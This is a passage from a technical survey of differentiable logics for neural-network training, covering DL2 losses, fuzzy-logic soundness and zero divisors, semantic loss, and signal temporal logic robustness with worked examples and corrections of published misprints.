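If two formulas are true in exactly the same cases, Theorem 1 implies that their DL2 losses are zero at exactly the same points, but the losses can differ elsewhere. *Scalable Regularization of Scene Graph Generation Models using Symbolic Theories* (Buffelli and Tsamoura, 2022) gives an example. The paper deals with networks that list the objects in an image and the relations among them, and trains them to respect background knowledge, such as that a horse cannot drink an eye. In its version of DL2, each atom is a statement X to which the network gives a value w between 0 and 1, and the loss of X is 1 − w.

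Their example compares (X₁ ∧ X₂) ∨ X₁ with plain X₁. Both are true whenever X₁ is true and false otherwise. The DL2 losses are

((1 − w₁) + (1 − w₂)) × (1 − w₁) and 1 − w₁.

Both losses are zero exactly when w₁ = 1, but neither formula always gives the larger loss. At w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, the longer formula has loss 0.16 and the shorter one 0.2. At w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2, the longer formula has loss 0.84 and the shorter one 0.6.

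The difference affects training as well as the reported loss. Raising w₂ from 0.4 to 1 while w₁ stays at 0.8 cuts the longer formula's loss from 0.16 to 0.04, so gradient descent also raises w₂, even though X₂ has no bearing on whether the formula is true. Once w₂ is 1, the longer formula's loss is (1 − w₁)², whose slope approaches zero as w₁ approaches 1. If descent could adjust w₁ directly with step size 0.1, w₁ would go from 0.8 to 1 in two steps under the plain formula, but under the longer one each step would cover only a fifth of the remaining distance, so w₁ would never reach 1.

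Rearranging the running example has a similar effect. The formula (y ≤ 1 ∧ z ≤ 2) ∨ (y ≤ 1 ∧ z ≥ 5) is equivalent to the original, but at y = 3 and z = 3 the original has loss 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 and the rearranged version has loss (2 + 1) × (2 + 2) = 12. Repeating an atom also changes the loss. At y = 1.5, the atom y ≤ 1 has loss 0.5, but "y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1" has loss 1, and "y ≤ 1 or y ≤ 1" has loss 0.25. A requirement that appears twice in a long specification thus gets double weight, whether or not its author intended that. The meaning of a small positive DL2 loss therefore depends on how the formula is written.

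Buffelli and Tsamoura contrast DL2 with *semantic loss*, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. Semantic loss treats the network's values as independent probabilities, computes the probability that the formula is true, and takes the negative logarithm. Equivalent formulas are true in the same cases, so they have the same semantic loss. In the example, both formulas have probability w₁. Fischer and colleagues object that semantic loss handles only constraints over output probabilities, and that computing it becomes intractable for large constraints with many variables. DL2 avoids that computation by combining only the losses of the formula's parts, but its value then depends on how the formula is written.

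That dependence can also be useful. Suppose a query requires the largest absolute value in a list a to be below b. Written as a single comparison, this gives a gradient only for the entry with the largest absolute value. Fischer and colleagues replace it with the equivalent requirement that every entry be below b in absolute value, and report that this makes such searches much faster. For the list (3, 2) and b = 1, the loss rises from 2 to 2 + 1 = 3, and both entries now have a nonzero gradient.

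### Later proofs and the sign of the product

Some comparisons of logics reverse the scale, so that a DL2 loss of 2 becomes a truth value of −2 and 0 is the highest value. The rule for "and" stays the same, because adding two negated losses gives the same result as negating their sum. The rule for "or" has to change because it multiplies the values. In the running example at z = 3, the atoms z ≤ 2 and z ≥ 5 have the values −1 and −2, and their product is +2, which is above the highest permitted value. Ślusarz and colleagues therefore put a minus sign in front of the product, which gives −2.

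Without the minus sign, the logic would be unsound. At y = 3 and z = 3, the atom y ≤ 1 has the value −2, so the whole formula would have the value −2 + 2 = 0, which means fully true, although both halves are false. The correct value is −2 − 2 = −4. When an "or" has more than two parts, the sign depends on their number. For example, the product of three atoms with the value −1 is already −1, and a fixed minus sign would wrongly make it +1. Affeldt and colleagues, whose 2024 Coq development allows any number of parts, therefore multiply the product of n parts by (−1)ⁿ⁺¹, which is −1 when n is even and +1 when n is odd.

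On this reversed scale, Ślusarz and colleagues proved in 2023 that DL2 is sound in their sense, which refers to provability in LJ. Their proof covers "and", "or" and quantifiers. They leave completeness aside because DL2 has no rules of its own for "not" and "implies". A heading in their paper calls DL2 "sound and incomplete", which seems to contradict Theorem 1, but they give no true formula with a non-zero value. For a formula without quantifiers, at a fixed input and fixed weights, completeness is the other half of Theorem 1.

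A year later Affeldt and colleagues proved soundness against Boolean truth and had Coq check every step. This is stronger evidence than a proof on paper, particularly in a field where the same exercise had exposed the error about Yager's logic. But the checked result covers only formulas without negation, and its formal language has only the comparisons ≤ and =, which leaves out < and ≠ and with them the ξ term. The negated specifications that DL2 uses to find counterexamples generally contain strict inequalities, so they fall outside the checked fragment. For those, the guarantee depends on the short argument above, which is simple enough that an error in it is unlikely.

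Whether such a theorem includes completeness depends on which values count as false. Affeldt and colleagues (2026) describe every negative DL2 value as false. Soundness for falsity then requires every formula with a negative value to be false. A true formula therefore cannot have a negative value, and since no value exceeds 0, its value must be 0. So two-sided soundness on this scale is the full equivalence of Theorem 1.

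The 2026 paper also gives DL2 its own proof calculus and shows in Rocq, the successor to Coq, that the calculus is sound in the proof-theoretic sense. The calculus distinguishes two kinds of "and", one that adds values and one that takes their minimum, and likewise two kinds of "or". This distinction would make no difference in ordinary logic, where repeating a statement changes nothing, but repeating one in DL2 changes the sum, so a calculus for DL2 has to track how often a formula uses each assumption.

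## When does full truth in a fuzzy logic mean that the formula is true?

In a fuzzy logic, only degree 1 counts as true. By the induction above, a formula without negation has degree 1 exactly when it is true in Boolean logic, provided that the atoms and both connectives meet their conditions. Every fuzzy logic meets the condition on "and", but some well-known ones fail the condition on "or". The published comparison rule for the atoms fails on negative numbers.

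### Four pairs of operations

The "and" of a fuzzy logic is a *t-norm*, a function T that takes two degrees of truth and returns a third. The order and grouping of the inputs don't matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and T(a, 1) = a for every degree a. The matching "or" is the *t-conorm* S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), which follows the Boolean law that "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)".

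| Logic | a "and" b | a "or" b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)ᵖ + (1 − b)ᵖ)^(1/p), 0) | min((aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p), 1) |

Yager's logic has a parameter p, usually at least 1. At p = 1 its operations are those of Łukasiewicz logic, and as p grows they approach those of Gödel logic.

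Product logic is more like DL2 than it appears in the table. If the loss of a formula is 1 minus its degree of truth, and two parts have losses ℓ and m, then their "or" has loss ℓm, as in DL2. Their "and" has loss ℓ + m − ℓm, which is DL2's sum minus a term that keeps the result from exceeding 1.

### "And" works for every t-norm

An "and" is fully true exactly when both parts are. Suppose T(a, b) = 1. Raising b to 1 cannot lower the result, so T(a, 1) is also 1. But T(a, 1) = a, so a = 1, and the same argument with the inputs exchanged gives b = 1. Conversely, T(1, 1) = 1.

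### "Or" requires a t-norm without zero divisors

By definition, S(a, b) equals 1 exactly when T(1 − a, 1 − b) equals 0. If a = 1, then T(1 − a, 1 − b) is T(0, 1 − b), which is at most T(0, 1) = 0. One fully true part therefore makes the "or" fully true, whatever the t-norm.

The converse can fail. For S(a, b) = 1 to imply that a or b is 1, T(u, v) may be 0 only when u or v is 0. Two positive degrees whose "and" is 0 are called *zero divisors*, so the condition on "or" holds exactly when the t-norm has none.

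A t-norm has zero divisors if it maps some pair of positive truth values to 0. The Gödel and product t-norms have none, because the minimum and the product of two positive numbers are both positive. Łukasiewicz's t-norm has many, such as 0.5 and 0.5, which is why its "or" can be fully true when both parts are only half true.

In Yager's logic, full truth does not guarantee that the formula is true for any finite p. The "or" of two equal degrees c is the smaller of 2^(1/p) × c and 1, so it reaches 1 as soon as c reaches 2^(−1/p), which is about 0.71 for p = 2 and 0.93 for p = 10. This threshold approaches 1 as p grows but never equals it, so only the limit, Gödel's logic, avoids the problem. Affeldt and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that Yager's logic is isomorphic to Łukasiewicz's. Replacing each degree's distance from full truth, 1 − a, with (1 − a)ᵖ turns the first logic into the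 second. This relabelling leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so it cannot remove zero divisors.

When "not" subtracts a degree from 1, the proof of soundness also relies on "and" having no zero divisors, meaning that it is fully false only when one of its parts is fully false. Gödel's and product logic both meet this requirement.

### A false formula with full truth

The remaining condition concerns the atoms. Under the scaled comparison introduced earlier, which comes from Ślusarz and colleagues, a ≤ b has the degree

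1 − max((a − b)/(a + b), 0).

For positive a and b, this is 1 when a ≤ b. Otherwise it equals 2b/(a + b), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The condition on atoms therefore holds when both numbers are positive.

In the running example, (y ≤ 1) ∧ (z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5), again with y = 1 and z = 3, the atom y ≤ 1 has degree 1. The atom z ≤ 2 has degree 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and z ≥ 5, read as 5 ≤ z, has degree 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Since T(1, v) = v, the whole formula has the same degree as z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5.

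| Logic | Degree of the false formula | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Yager, p = 3 | 0.977 | 0.023 |

In Łukasiewicz logic, the "or" is fully true at every positive z, not only at z = 3, because the degrees of the two atoms add up to at least 1.54 everywhere between 2 and 5. The logical loss would therefore be zero at every positive z, and a network trained with it would receive no signal about the forbidden gap.

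With p = 3, Yager's logic detects the violation at z = 3 but misses violations from just above z = 2 to about 2.49. With p = 10, the undetected interval shrinks to about 0.0015, which few users would notice in testing. Some interval remains for every finite p, because just above 2 the atom z ≤ 2 is almost fully true and the other atom's truth value is enough to make up the difference.

In Łukasiewicz's logic, even a formula with a single atom can be fully true when it is false, if the atom is written twice. For example, "z ≤ 2 or z ≤ 2" is fully true whenever the atom has degree at least 0.5, which holds for every z up to 6. In product logic, the repetition raises the degree at z = 3 from 0.8 to 0.96, but no number of repetitions raises it to 1.

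The table also shows why a high degree is weak evidence of truth. Product logic gives the false formula a degree of 0.95, and Gödel's logic gives a degree of 0.9975 at z = 2.01, which is still in the gap. Any cut-off below 1 would accept some outputs that violate the specification.

The degree also doesn't measure the size of a violation. The atoms 5 ≤ 3 and 105 ≤ 103 are both violated by 2, but their degrees are 0.75 and about 0.99. Rewriting an atom in an equivalent form can change its degree even more. At y = 1.1, the atom y ≤ 1 has degree 0.95, while the equivalent y − 1 ≤ 0 has degree 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. When the right side is zero, every violation has degree 0, so the degree is a flat 0/1 indicator of whether the atom holds.

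### Comparisons of negative numbers

The published comparison divides by a + b, so it is undefined when that sum is zero and in effect tests the opposite inequality when the sum is negative. For the false atom −1 ≤ −3, the difference a − b is 2 and the sum is −4, so the quotient is −0.5, the maximum is 0, and the atom has full truth. The true atom −3 ≤ −1 has degree only 0.5.

In 2024 Affeldt and colleagues published a revised rule. When a = −b, where the original divides by zero, the new rule uses the Boolean verdict, 1 or 0. Otherwise, it replaces any negative result with 0. Neither change affects the result when a and b are both negative. The last column of the table shows the results of also dividing by the absolute value |a + b|.

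| Atom | Boolean truth | 2023 rule | 2024 rule as printed | 2024 rule with \|a + b\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ≤ 3 | false | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −3 ≤ −1 | true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 ≤ −3 | false | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 ≤ −1 | false | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ −1 | false | undefined | 0 | 0 |

With the absolute value, the quotient is positive exactly when a > b, so the atom is fully true exactly when it is true, and fully false only when it is false. A remaining weakness is that when a is positive and b is negative, the atom has degree 0 however large the violation is.

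The rule printed in the 2024 paper conflicts with a theorem in the same paper. Affeldt and colleagues proved in Coq that Gödel's and product logic are sound, but under the printed rule, −1 ≤ −3 is a counterexample. Coq should not accept a proof of a false statement, so the definition in the formal development presumably differs from the printed one. A programmer who copies the rule from the paper would still get the faulty version. The table in Affeldt and colleagues' 2026 paper has a different rule, which appears to assign full truth whenever a = −b and would therefore make 1 ≤ −1 fully true.

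Negative numbers are common in practice. Log-probabilities, for example, are never positive, and DL2's experiments included constraints on them. Suppose a specification requires a log-probability q to be at least −2 (the atom −2 ≤ q). At q = −5 the requirement fails, but the printed rule gives the atom degree 1. At q = −1 the requirement holds, but the degree is only 0.67, and it rises as q falls towards −2. Training would therefore lower q to −2 when it already met the requirement, and would not correct it when it was too low.

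### How the verdict on Yager's logic changed

The 2023 paper by Ślusarz and colleagues is inconsistent about Łukasiewicz's logic. The text states that all the fuzzy logics except Łukasiewicz's are sound, but the summary table lists all four, including Yager's, as sound.

They explain the exception by saying that Łukasiewicz's implication is too weak, because "φ implies ψ" is fully true whenever the degree of φ is no higher than that of ψ. They add that the proof would work if the language left out either negation or implication. However, the running example contains neither, and it is still a counterexample with the customary Łukasiewicz "or". It is also a counterexample under their own definition of soundness, since provability in LJ and Boolean truth coincide for such formulas.

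The table in the 2024 paper has "no" for both Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logic, because the work in Coq had exposed the faulty analogy described earlier. The correction is easy to check by hand. In Yager's logic with p = 2, the "or" of two atoms of degree 0.8 is fully true, although neither atom is fully true.

Affeldt and colleagues also found a second kind of error. The 2023 paper assumed without proof that its comparisons always return values between 0 and 1, but Coq required a proof. The assumption is false because 3 ≤ −1 has the value −1 under the 2023 rule. This breaks soundness in product logic, where the false formula "3 ≤ −1 and 3 ≤ −1" has the value (−1) × (−1) = 1. The 2024 rule removes this counterexample by raising negative results to 0.

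Affeldt and colleagues (2026) give each fuzzy logic two versions of each connective, so a logic's name no longer determines which "or" it uses. One version uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" in all four logics. The other uses the operations in the table at the start of this section. A formula in Łukasiewicz's logic meets both conditions if it uses only the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". With these operations, the running example would have degree 0.8. Anyone who relies on full truth therefore has to check which operations their software applies.

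### Negation and implication

Even where full truth guarantees that a formula is true, a true formula can have a lower degree. For example, ¬(5 ≤ 3) is true but has degree 0.25. Gödel's and product logic are therefore incomplete once formulas may contain negation, although both are complete for "and" and "or" over comparisons of positive numbers. Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logics also give ¬(5 ≤ 3) degree 0.25, because all four logics use the same comparison and, in the 2023 and 2024 papers, the same negation.

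For Gödel's and product logic, the 2026 paper uses a different negation, the one customary in the algebraic study of these logics. It gives ¬φ the value 1 if φ has the value 0, and the value 0 otherwise. This causes worse errors when atoms have intermediate degrees. The atom 5 ≤ 3 has degree 0.75, so ¬(5 ≤ 3) has the value 0 although it is true, and ¬¬(5 ≤ 3) has the value 1 although it is false. With the older negation, ¬¬(5 ≤ 3) has the value 0.75 again. Affeldt and colleagues prove that applying the new negation twice does not always restore the original value. The example also shows that, with their comparison and this negation, agreement with Boolean logic cannot hold for every formula.

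Implication causes similar problems. In the 2023 paper, "φ implies ψ" has the degree max(1 − a, b) in Gödel's logic, where a and b are the degrees of φ and ψ. For the network f(x) = 3x, the specification again requires that every input within 0.1 of the data point shift the output by at most 0.2. An input at distance 0.15 lies outside this region, so the implication is true there whatever the output. But the premise 0.15 ≤ 0.1 has degree 0.8 and the conclusion 0.45 ≤ 0.2 has degree about 0.62, so the implication has degree max(0.2, 0.62) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.38 even though the specification does not apply to this input. DL2 avoids this penalty by keeping the condition on the input out of the formula.

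Rewriting ¬(5 ≤ 3) as 3 < 5 before translation removes the negation, but the logic then needs an exact rule for strict comparisons. That rule must be discontinuous where the two sides are equal, as it is in DL2.

### Atoms that a network learns

All the atoms so far compare two numbers, so arithmetic determines whether they are true. In other applications a neural network supplies the degree of an atom directly, as in Logic Tensor Networks, a framework for combining logic with learning. For example, a network outputs the degree of "image x shows a cat", and training raises the degree of formulas such as "every cat is an animal". If the output for some image is 0.8, no calculation can determine whether the atom is true, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

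Slusarz and colleagues observed in 2022 that fuzzy logics in general do not specify where to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into true and false. If the threshold is below 1, the result depends on whether one applies it to each atom and then evaluates the formula in the Boolean semantics, or computes the degree of truth of the whole formula and applies the threshold to that.

In Gödel's logic without negation, the two methods always agree, because the minimum of two degrees reaches the threshold exactly when both degrees do, and the maximum exactly when at least one does. In product logic they can disagree in both directions. With a threshold of 0.5, two atoms of degree 0.6 are true, but their "and" has degree 0.36. Two atoms of degree 0.4 are false, but their "or" has degree 0.64. Long formulas make the disagreement worse. If 100 atoms each have degree 0.99, their "and" has degree 0.37 in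 product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz's.

Suppose an atom counts as true when its degree reaches some positive threshold, and negation subtracts from 1. If a formula has full truth (degree 1) in Gödel's or product logic, then it is true in the Boolean semantics under every such threshold. An atom of degree 1 reaches any threshold, and an atom of degree 0 reaches none. Because these logics have no zero divisors, an "or" has degree 1 only if one of its parts does, and an "and" has degree 0 only if one of its parts does. The result fails in Łukasiewicz's logic, where the "or" of three atoms of degree 0.4 is fully true although none of them reaches a threshold of 0.5.

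The converse does not hold for any threshold below 1. With a threshold of 0.5, an atom of degree 0.8 counts as true but has a loss of 0.2. For learned atoms, zero loss is therefore a sound but incomplete test of whether a formula is true. Zero loss may also be unattainable, because the usual output functions, such as the sigmoid, never return exactly 1.

No threshold can ensure that a learned atom means what its name suggests. If a network gives "shows a cat" degree 0 for every image, "every cat is an animal" is fully true, since max(1 − 0, b) = 1 whatever the degree b of "shows an animal". The logical loss is zero even on photographs of cats. Only labelled examples, or further formulas, tie the atom to actual cats. A comparison such as z ≤ 2 has a meaning fixed in advance, and training can change only the number z.

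### Semantic loss

The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues, which came up earlier as a contrast to DL2, uses independent probabilities instead of degrees of truth. Each output pᵢ of the network is the probability that a Boolean variable Xᵢ is true. An *assignment* makes every variable either true or false, and its probability is the product of pᵢ over the true variables and 1 − pᵢ over the false ones. The loss of a formula is

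−log(total probability of the assignments that satisfy the formula).

Suppose exactly one of two labels must apply, and the network returns p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2. Two assignments satisfy the formula. The one with only the first label has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the one with only the second has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.74, so the loss is −ln 0.74 ≈ 0.30.

The probabilities of all assignments add up to 1, so the loss is zero exactly when every assignment that violates the formula has probability 0. In the example, this happens only when one output is 1 and the other is 0. Other formulas can have zero loss without every output being 0 or 1. For "X₁ or X₂", the loss is zero whenever p₁ = 1, even if p₂ = 0.5, because both assignments in which X₁ is true satisfy the formula.

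Zero semantic loss also means that the network's thresholded outputs satisfy the formula. Suppose a label applies when its probability reaches a given positive threshold. Then every label that applies has a positive probability of being true, and every other label has a positive probability of being false. The resulting assignment therefore has positive probability, and at zero loss only satisfying assignments do. The converse fails here too, since outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give exactly one label at a threshold of 0.5 but have a loss of 0.30.

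The total probability of a formula equals its degree in product logic when each variable occurs only once, but the two can differ when a variable occurs more than once. The table below compares two formulas about a single variable with p = 0.5, where the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A.

| Formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X ∨ ¬X | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
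| X ∨ X | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first formula is true under every assignment and the second is not, but each fuzzy logic gives them the same degree. Any compositional translation must do this, because X and ¬X both have degree 0.5 and it computes the degree of the "or" from those two numbers alone. If the result is below 1, as in Gödel's and product logic, "X or ¬X" has a positive loss although it cannot be false. If the result is 1, as in Łukasiewicz's logic, "X or X" has zero loss although X is only half true.

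Semantic loss avoids the dilemma because it evaluates whole assignments. A formula with 30 variables has more than a billion assignments, so practical methods depend on a compact representation of the formula.

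## What does the sign of a robustness value in signal temporal logic guarantee?

Signal temporal logic (STL) gives each formula a signed number, its robustness. A formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if it is negative, but it may be either if its robustness is 0. Whether the logic is sound therefore depends on how one treats 0, and published conclusions differ.

### Computing the value

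STL formulas describe *signals*, such as a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle over time. Each atom has the form f ≥ 0, where f is a real-valued function of the signal's current value, so y ≤ 1 becomes 1 − y ≥ 0. The logic adds the operators "always" and "eventually", which can carry a time limit. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), use these rules:

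| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ at any time in the interval |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ at any time in the interval |

The rules for compound formulas also compute ordinary truth if +1 stands for true and −1 for false. Robustness differs only at the atoms, where it uses the margin f instead of +1 or −1.

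Suppose a robot moves for three steps and must always stay at least 1 metre from obstacles and eventually come within 1 metre of its goal.

| Step | Distance to obstacle | Margin for "at least 1" | Distance to goal | Margin for "at most 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The "always" part has robustness 0.5, the smallest obstacle margin. The "eventually" part has robustness 0.8, the largest goal margin. Their conjunction has robustness 0.5 and is true. If the robot passed 0.4 metres from an obstacle at step 1, the robustness would drop to −0.6. An average would hide this violation, since the obstacle margins would be 2, −0.6 and 1, which average 0.8.

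STL also has an "until" operator. To evaluate "stay clear of obstacles until the goal is near", we treat each step as a possible arrival time and take the smallest of the goal margin at that step and the obstacle margins at all earlier steps. This gives −3 for step 0, −1 for step 1 and 0.5 for step 2. The robustness is the largest of these values, 0.5.

A formula without temporal operators is evaluated at a single time, so the same rules apply to the running example, (y ≤ 1) ∧ (z ≤ 2 ∨ z ≥ 5). At y = 1 and z = 3, the atom y ≤ 1 has robustness 0, z ≤ 2 has −1 and z ≥ 5 has −2. The "or" has robustness −1, and so does the whole formula, which is false there.

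### The sign theorem

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) proved the basic result for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. A formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if it is negative. A true formula therefore has robustness of at least 0, and a false one at most 0.

The proof is a paired induction like the one for negation in fuzzy logics. A positive margin makes an atom true and a negative margin makes it false. "Not" changes the sign of the value, which swaps the two cases. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts' values, so both parts are true if the result is positive, and at least one is false if it is negative. The argument for "or" is symmetric, using the larger value. "Always" behaves like a long "and", and "eventually" like a long "or". It follows that a true formula cannot have a negative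 value and a false one cannot have a positive value.

The size of the robustness value also indicates how much a signal can be disturbed without changing whether it satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas compare two signals that both satisfy the rule "whenever the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units". One of them barely satisfies it, and a little noise makes it break the rule. They prove that if a signal has a robustness ε other than 0, then every signal that differs from it by less than |ε| at all times gives the formula the same truth value.

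This holds because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change among its parts, and negating a value doesn't affect how much it changes. If every atom's value changes by less than 0.5, the robustness of the whole formula also changes by less than 0.5, so it cannot fall from 0.5 to 0. In the robot example, the conjunction stays true if every distance changes by less than 0.5 metres. If the distance at step 1 drops from 1.5 to 1.1 metres, the robustness is still 0.1, but if it drops to 0.9 metres, the robustness is −0.1.

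The units of the guarantee depend on how the atoms are defined. Fainekos and Pappas define an atom as a region and its value as the distance to the region's boundary, negative outside the region, so the robustness is in the signal's own units. Donzé and Maler allow any function f, so their version of the theorem limits the change in f rather than in the signal. For the atom d² − 1 ≥ 0 at d = 3, the value is 8, but d can fall by only 2 before it reaches the boundary. Multiplying f by ten makes the robustness ten times as large, but d can still fall by only 2.

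The theorem covers changes in a signal's values but guarantees little about changes in timing. Suppose a signal must reach at least 2 within three steps and has the values 0, 0 and 5. The robustness is 3, but if the peak comes one step late, the three values are all 0 and the robustness is −2. The theorem still holds because the last value changed by 5, which is more than 3. Donzé and Maler define a separate *time robustness*, which measures how far events can shift before the verdict changes.

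Robustness can also understate how much a signal can safely change. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, the signal is constantly 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each atom has robustness 1 at 0, so the "or" has robustness 1. But the two ranges together cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 and still satisfy the formula. The rule for "or" uses the robustness of each range separately, so it doesn't account for their overlap. For true formulas built only from "and", "always" and atoms or negated atoms, Fainekos and Pappas prove that the robustness equals the exact tolerance.

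### Why zero decides nothing

The running example is true at y = 1 and z = 1, but its robustness there is 0, because y ≤ 1 has value 0 and the "or" has value 1. Replacing y ≤ 1 with y < 1 would make the formula false but leave its robustness at 0, since both comparisons have the margin 1 − y. As Fainekos and Pappas explain, a point at distance 0 is on the boundary of a region, but the distance does not show whether the boundary belongs to the region.

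Equality is the clearest case. The versions of STL for neural networks give a = b the value −|a − b|, so 3 = 3 has the value 0. Negation flips the sign, so ¬(3 = 3) also has the value 0. The first formula is true and the second is false, so no rule based only on the value can classify both correctly.

| Treatment of the value 0 | 3 = 3 | ¬(3 = 3) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts as true | true | true | unsound: a false formula passes |
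| counts as false | false | false | incomplete: a true formula fails |
| no verdict | undecided | undecided | every verdict is correct, but some formulas get none |

Requiring a positive robustness value is especially limiting for equalities, because −|a − b| is never positive and so no equality could count as true. Counting 0 as true gives the right answer for every comparison with ≤ or =, but then a formula and its negation both count as true when their robustness is 0.

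Several papers state the theorem without the exception for robustness 0. Donzé and Maler define the sign of 0 as +1 and say that a formula's truth value always equals the sign of its robustness. This is correct for an atom with f = 0 but not for its negation, which also has robustness 0 and therefore sign +1, even though their rule for "not" makes it false. The statement holds for every non-zero value. Slusarz and colleagues use the opposite convention and count only values above 0 as true. This fails for 3 = 3, which has robustness 0 but is true in ordinary Boolean logic.

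Pushing negation down to the atoms, as DL2 does, leaves the same ambiguity in strict comparisons. The negation of y ≤ 1 becomes 1 < y, with margin y − 1. At y = 1 the margin is 0 and the atom is false. DL2 separates the two cases with its constant ξ, but this introduces a jump in the loss. In their 2024 Coq work, Affeldt and colleagues considered removing 0 from the scale, but rejected this because it would complicate the comparisons and leave a point where the function is not differentiable.

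A robustness value of zero can also be ambiguous when no atom is on its boundary. For example, the formula "eventually x ≤ 0" is false for the signal x(t) = e^(−t), which approaches 0 but never reaches it. The atom's robustness at time t is −e^(−t), which is always negative, but the formula's robustness is the least upper bound of these values over unlimited time, which is 0. This cannot happen with finitely many time steps, because some step always attains the maximum.

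A robustness of 0 does not prove that a small change to the signal could change whether it satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas give the example always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0), which every signal satisfies. For the constant signal 0, both atoms have robustness 0, so the formula does too, but no change to the signal could make it false.

### A conjunction that keeps the sign

Taking the minimum over the parts of an "and" gives the right sign but little guidance for learning. If an "and" has two parts, both with the value −1, raising one to −0.5 leaves the minimum at −1. A learning method that tries small changes would measure no improvement from this partial progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), call this the shadowing problem and designed a different way to compute the value of an "and" to avoid it.

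Let ρ₁, …, ρₙ be the values of the parts and let s be the smallest of them. Each part has a relative distance from the smallest, rᵢ = (ρᵢ − s)/s. With a fixed parameter ν > 0, the value of the conjunction is

- if s < 0: the sum of s × e^(rᵢ) × e^(νrᵢ), divided by the sum of e^(νrᵢ)
- if s > 0: the sum of ρᵢ × e^(−νrᵢ), divided by the sum of e^(−νrᵢ)
- if s = 0: 0

The result has the same sign as s. When s is negative, every term in the numerator is negative and the denominator is positive, because exponentials are positive, so the result is negative. When s is positive, every ρᵢ is at least s, so the result is a weighted average of positive numbers. Varnai and Dimarogonas obtain "or" by negating the parts, combining them with this "and" and negating the result, so its sign is that of the largest part. The proof of the sign theorem used only these sign properties of the minimum and maximum,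 so the theorem still holds.

At y = 1 and z = 3, with ν = 1, the "or" in the running example combines −1 and −2 into about −1.27. Combining this with 0, the value of y ≤ 1, gives about −1.05. Both this result and the −1 from the minimum and maximum correctly indicate a violation.

The next table shows a conjunction whose first part stays at −1 while the second part improves, again with ν = 1.

| Second part | Minimum | Varnai–Dimarogonas "and" |
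|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.85 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.98 |

The value rises as the second part increases from −1 to about −0.12, as intended, but then falls back towards −1. When the parts are −1 and 1, the slope of the value is about 0.82 with respect to the violated part and about −0.07 with respect to the satisfied part. A gradient step that raises the value of the conjunction therefore lowers the satisfied part slightly while raising the violated part much more. The sign stays correct throughout, but a higher value does not always mean that the parts have improved.

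The grouping of the parts also affects the value, so the definition takes all n parts at once. With ν = 1, combining 1, 1 and 2 all at once gives about 1.16, combining the two ones first gives 1.27, and combining 1 and 2 first gives 1.12. Software that turns a long "and" into nested pairs therefore changes the value, though never its sign. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that some such dependence is unavoidable. If grouping made no difference and repeating a part changed nothing, then 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2 would both reduce to 1, 2 and get the same value, even though one part is higher in the second list.

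They also prove that no definition of "and" can keep the sign, return ρ when all its parts equal ρ, and be smooth everywhere. When one part is positive and the other crosses 0, the conjunction changes sign, so by continuity it is 0 at the crossing. Starting from the point where both parts are 0, raising either part alone therefore leaves the conjunction at 0, so its slope with respect to each part is 0 there. If the function were smooth, raising both parts to a small ε would then give a value much less than ε, but the value has to be ε. Their own conjunction is smooth wherever one part is strictly the smallest, including where that part crosses 0.

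Some published versions of these formulas contain misprints, so anyone implementing them should check that the result has the same sign as the smallest part. The 2022 paper by Slusarz and colleagues has s in place of ρᵢ in the positive case, which reduces the result to the plain minimum. This preserves the sign but loses the credit for partial progress. Varnai and Dimarogonas misprint an older alternative, the arithmetic-geometric mean robustness of Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta. For an unsatisfied conjunction, their formula averages max(ρᵢ, 0), which for the values −1 and 1 gives +0.5 and would wrongly indicate satisfaction. They describe this measure as preserving the sign, so the intended term is presumably min(ρᵢ, 0), which gives −0.5.

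### Is this logic sound?

In 2023 Ślusarz and colleagues titled their analysis "STL is neither sound nor complete". A year later Affeldt and colleagues reported a computer-checked proof that STL is sound. Both papers used Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction operator, so the difference comes from other definitions.

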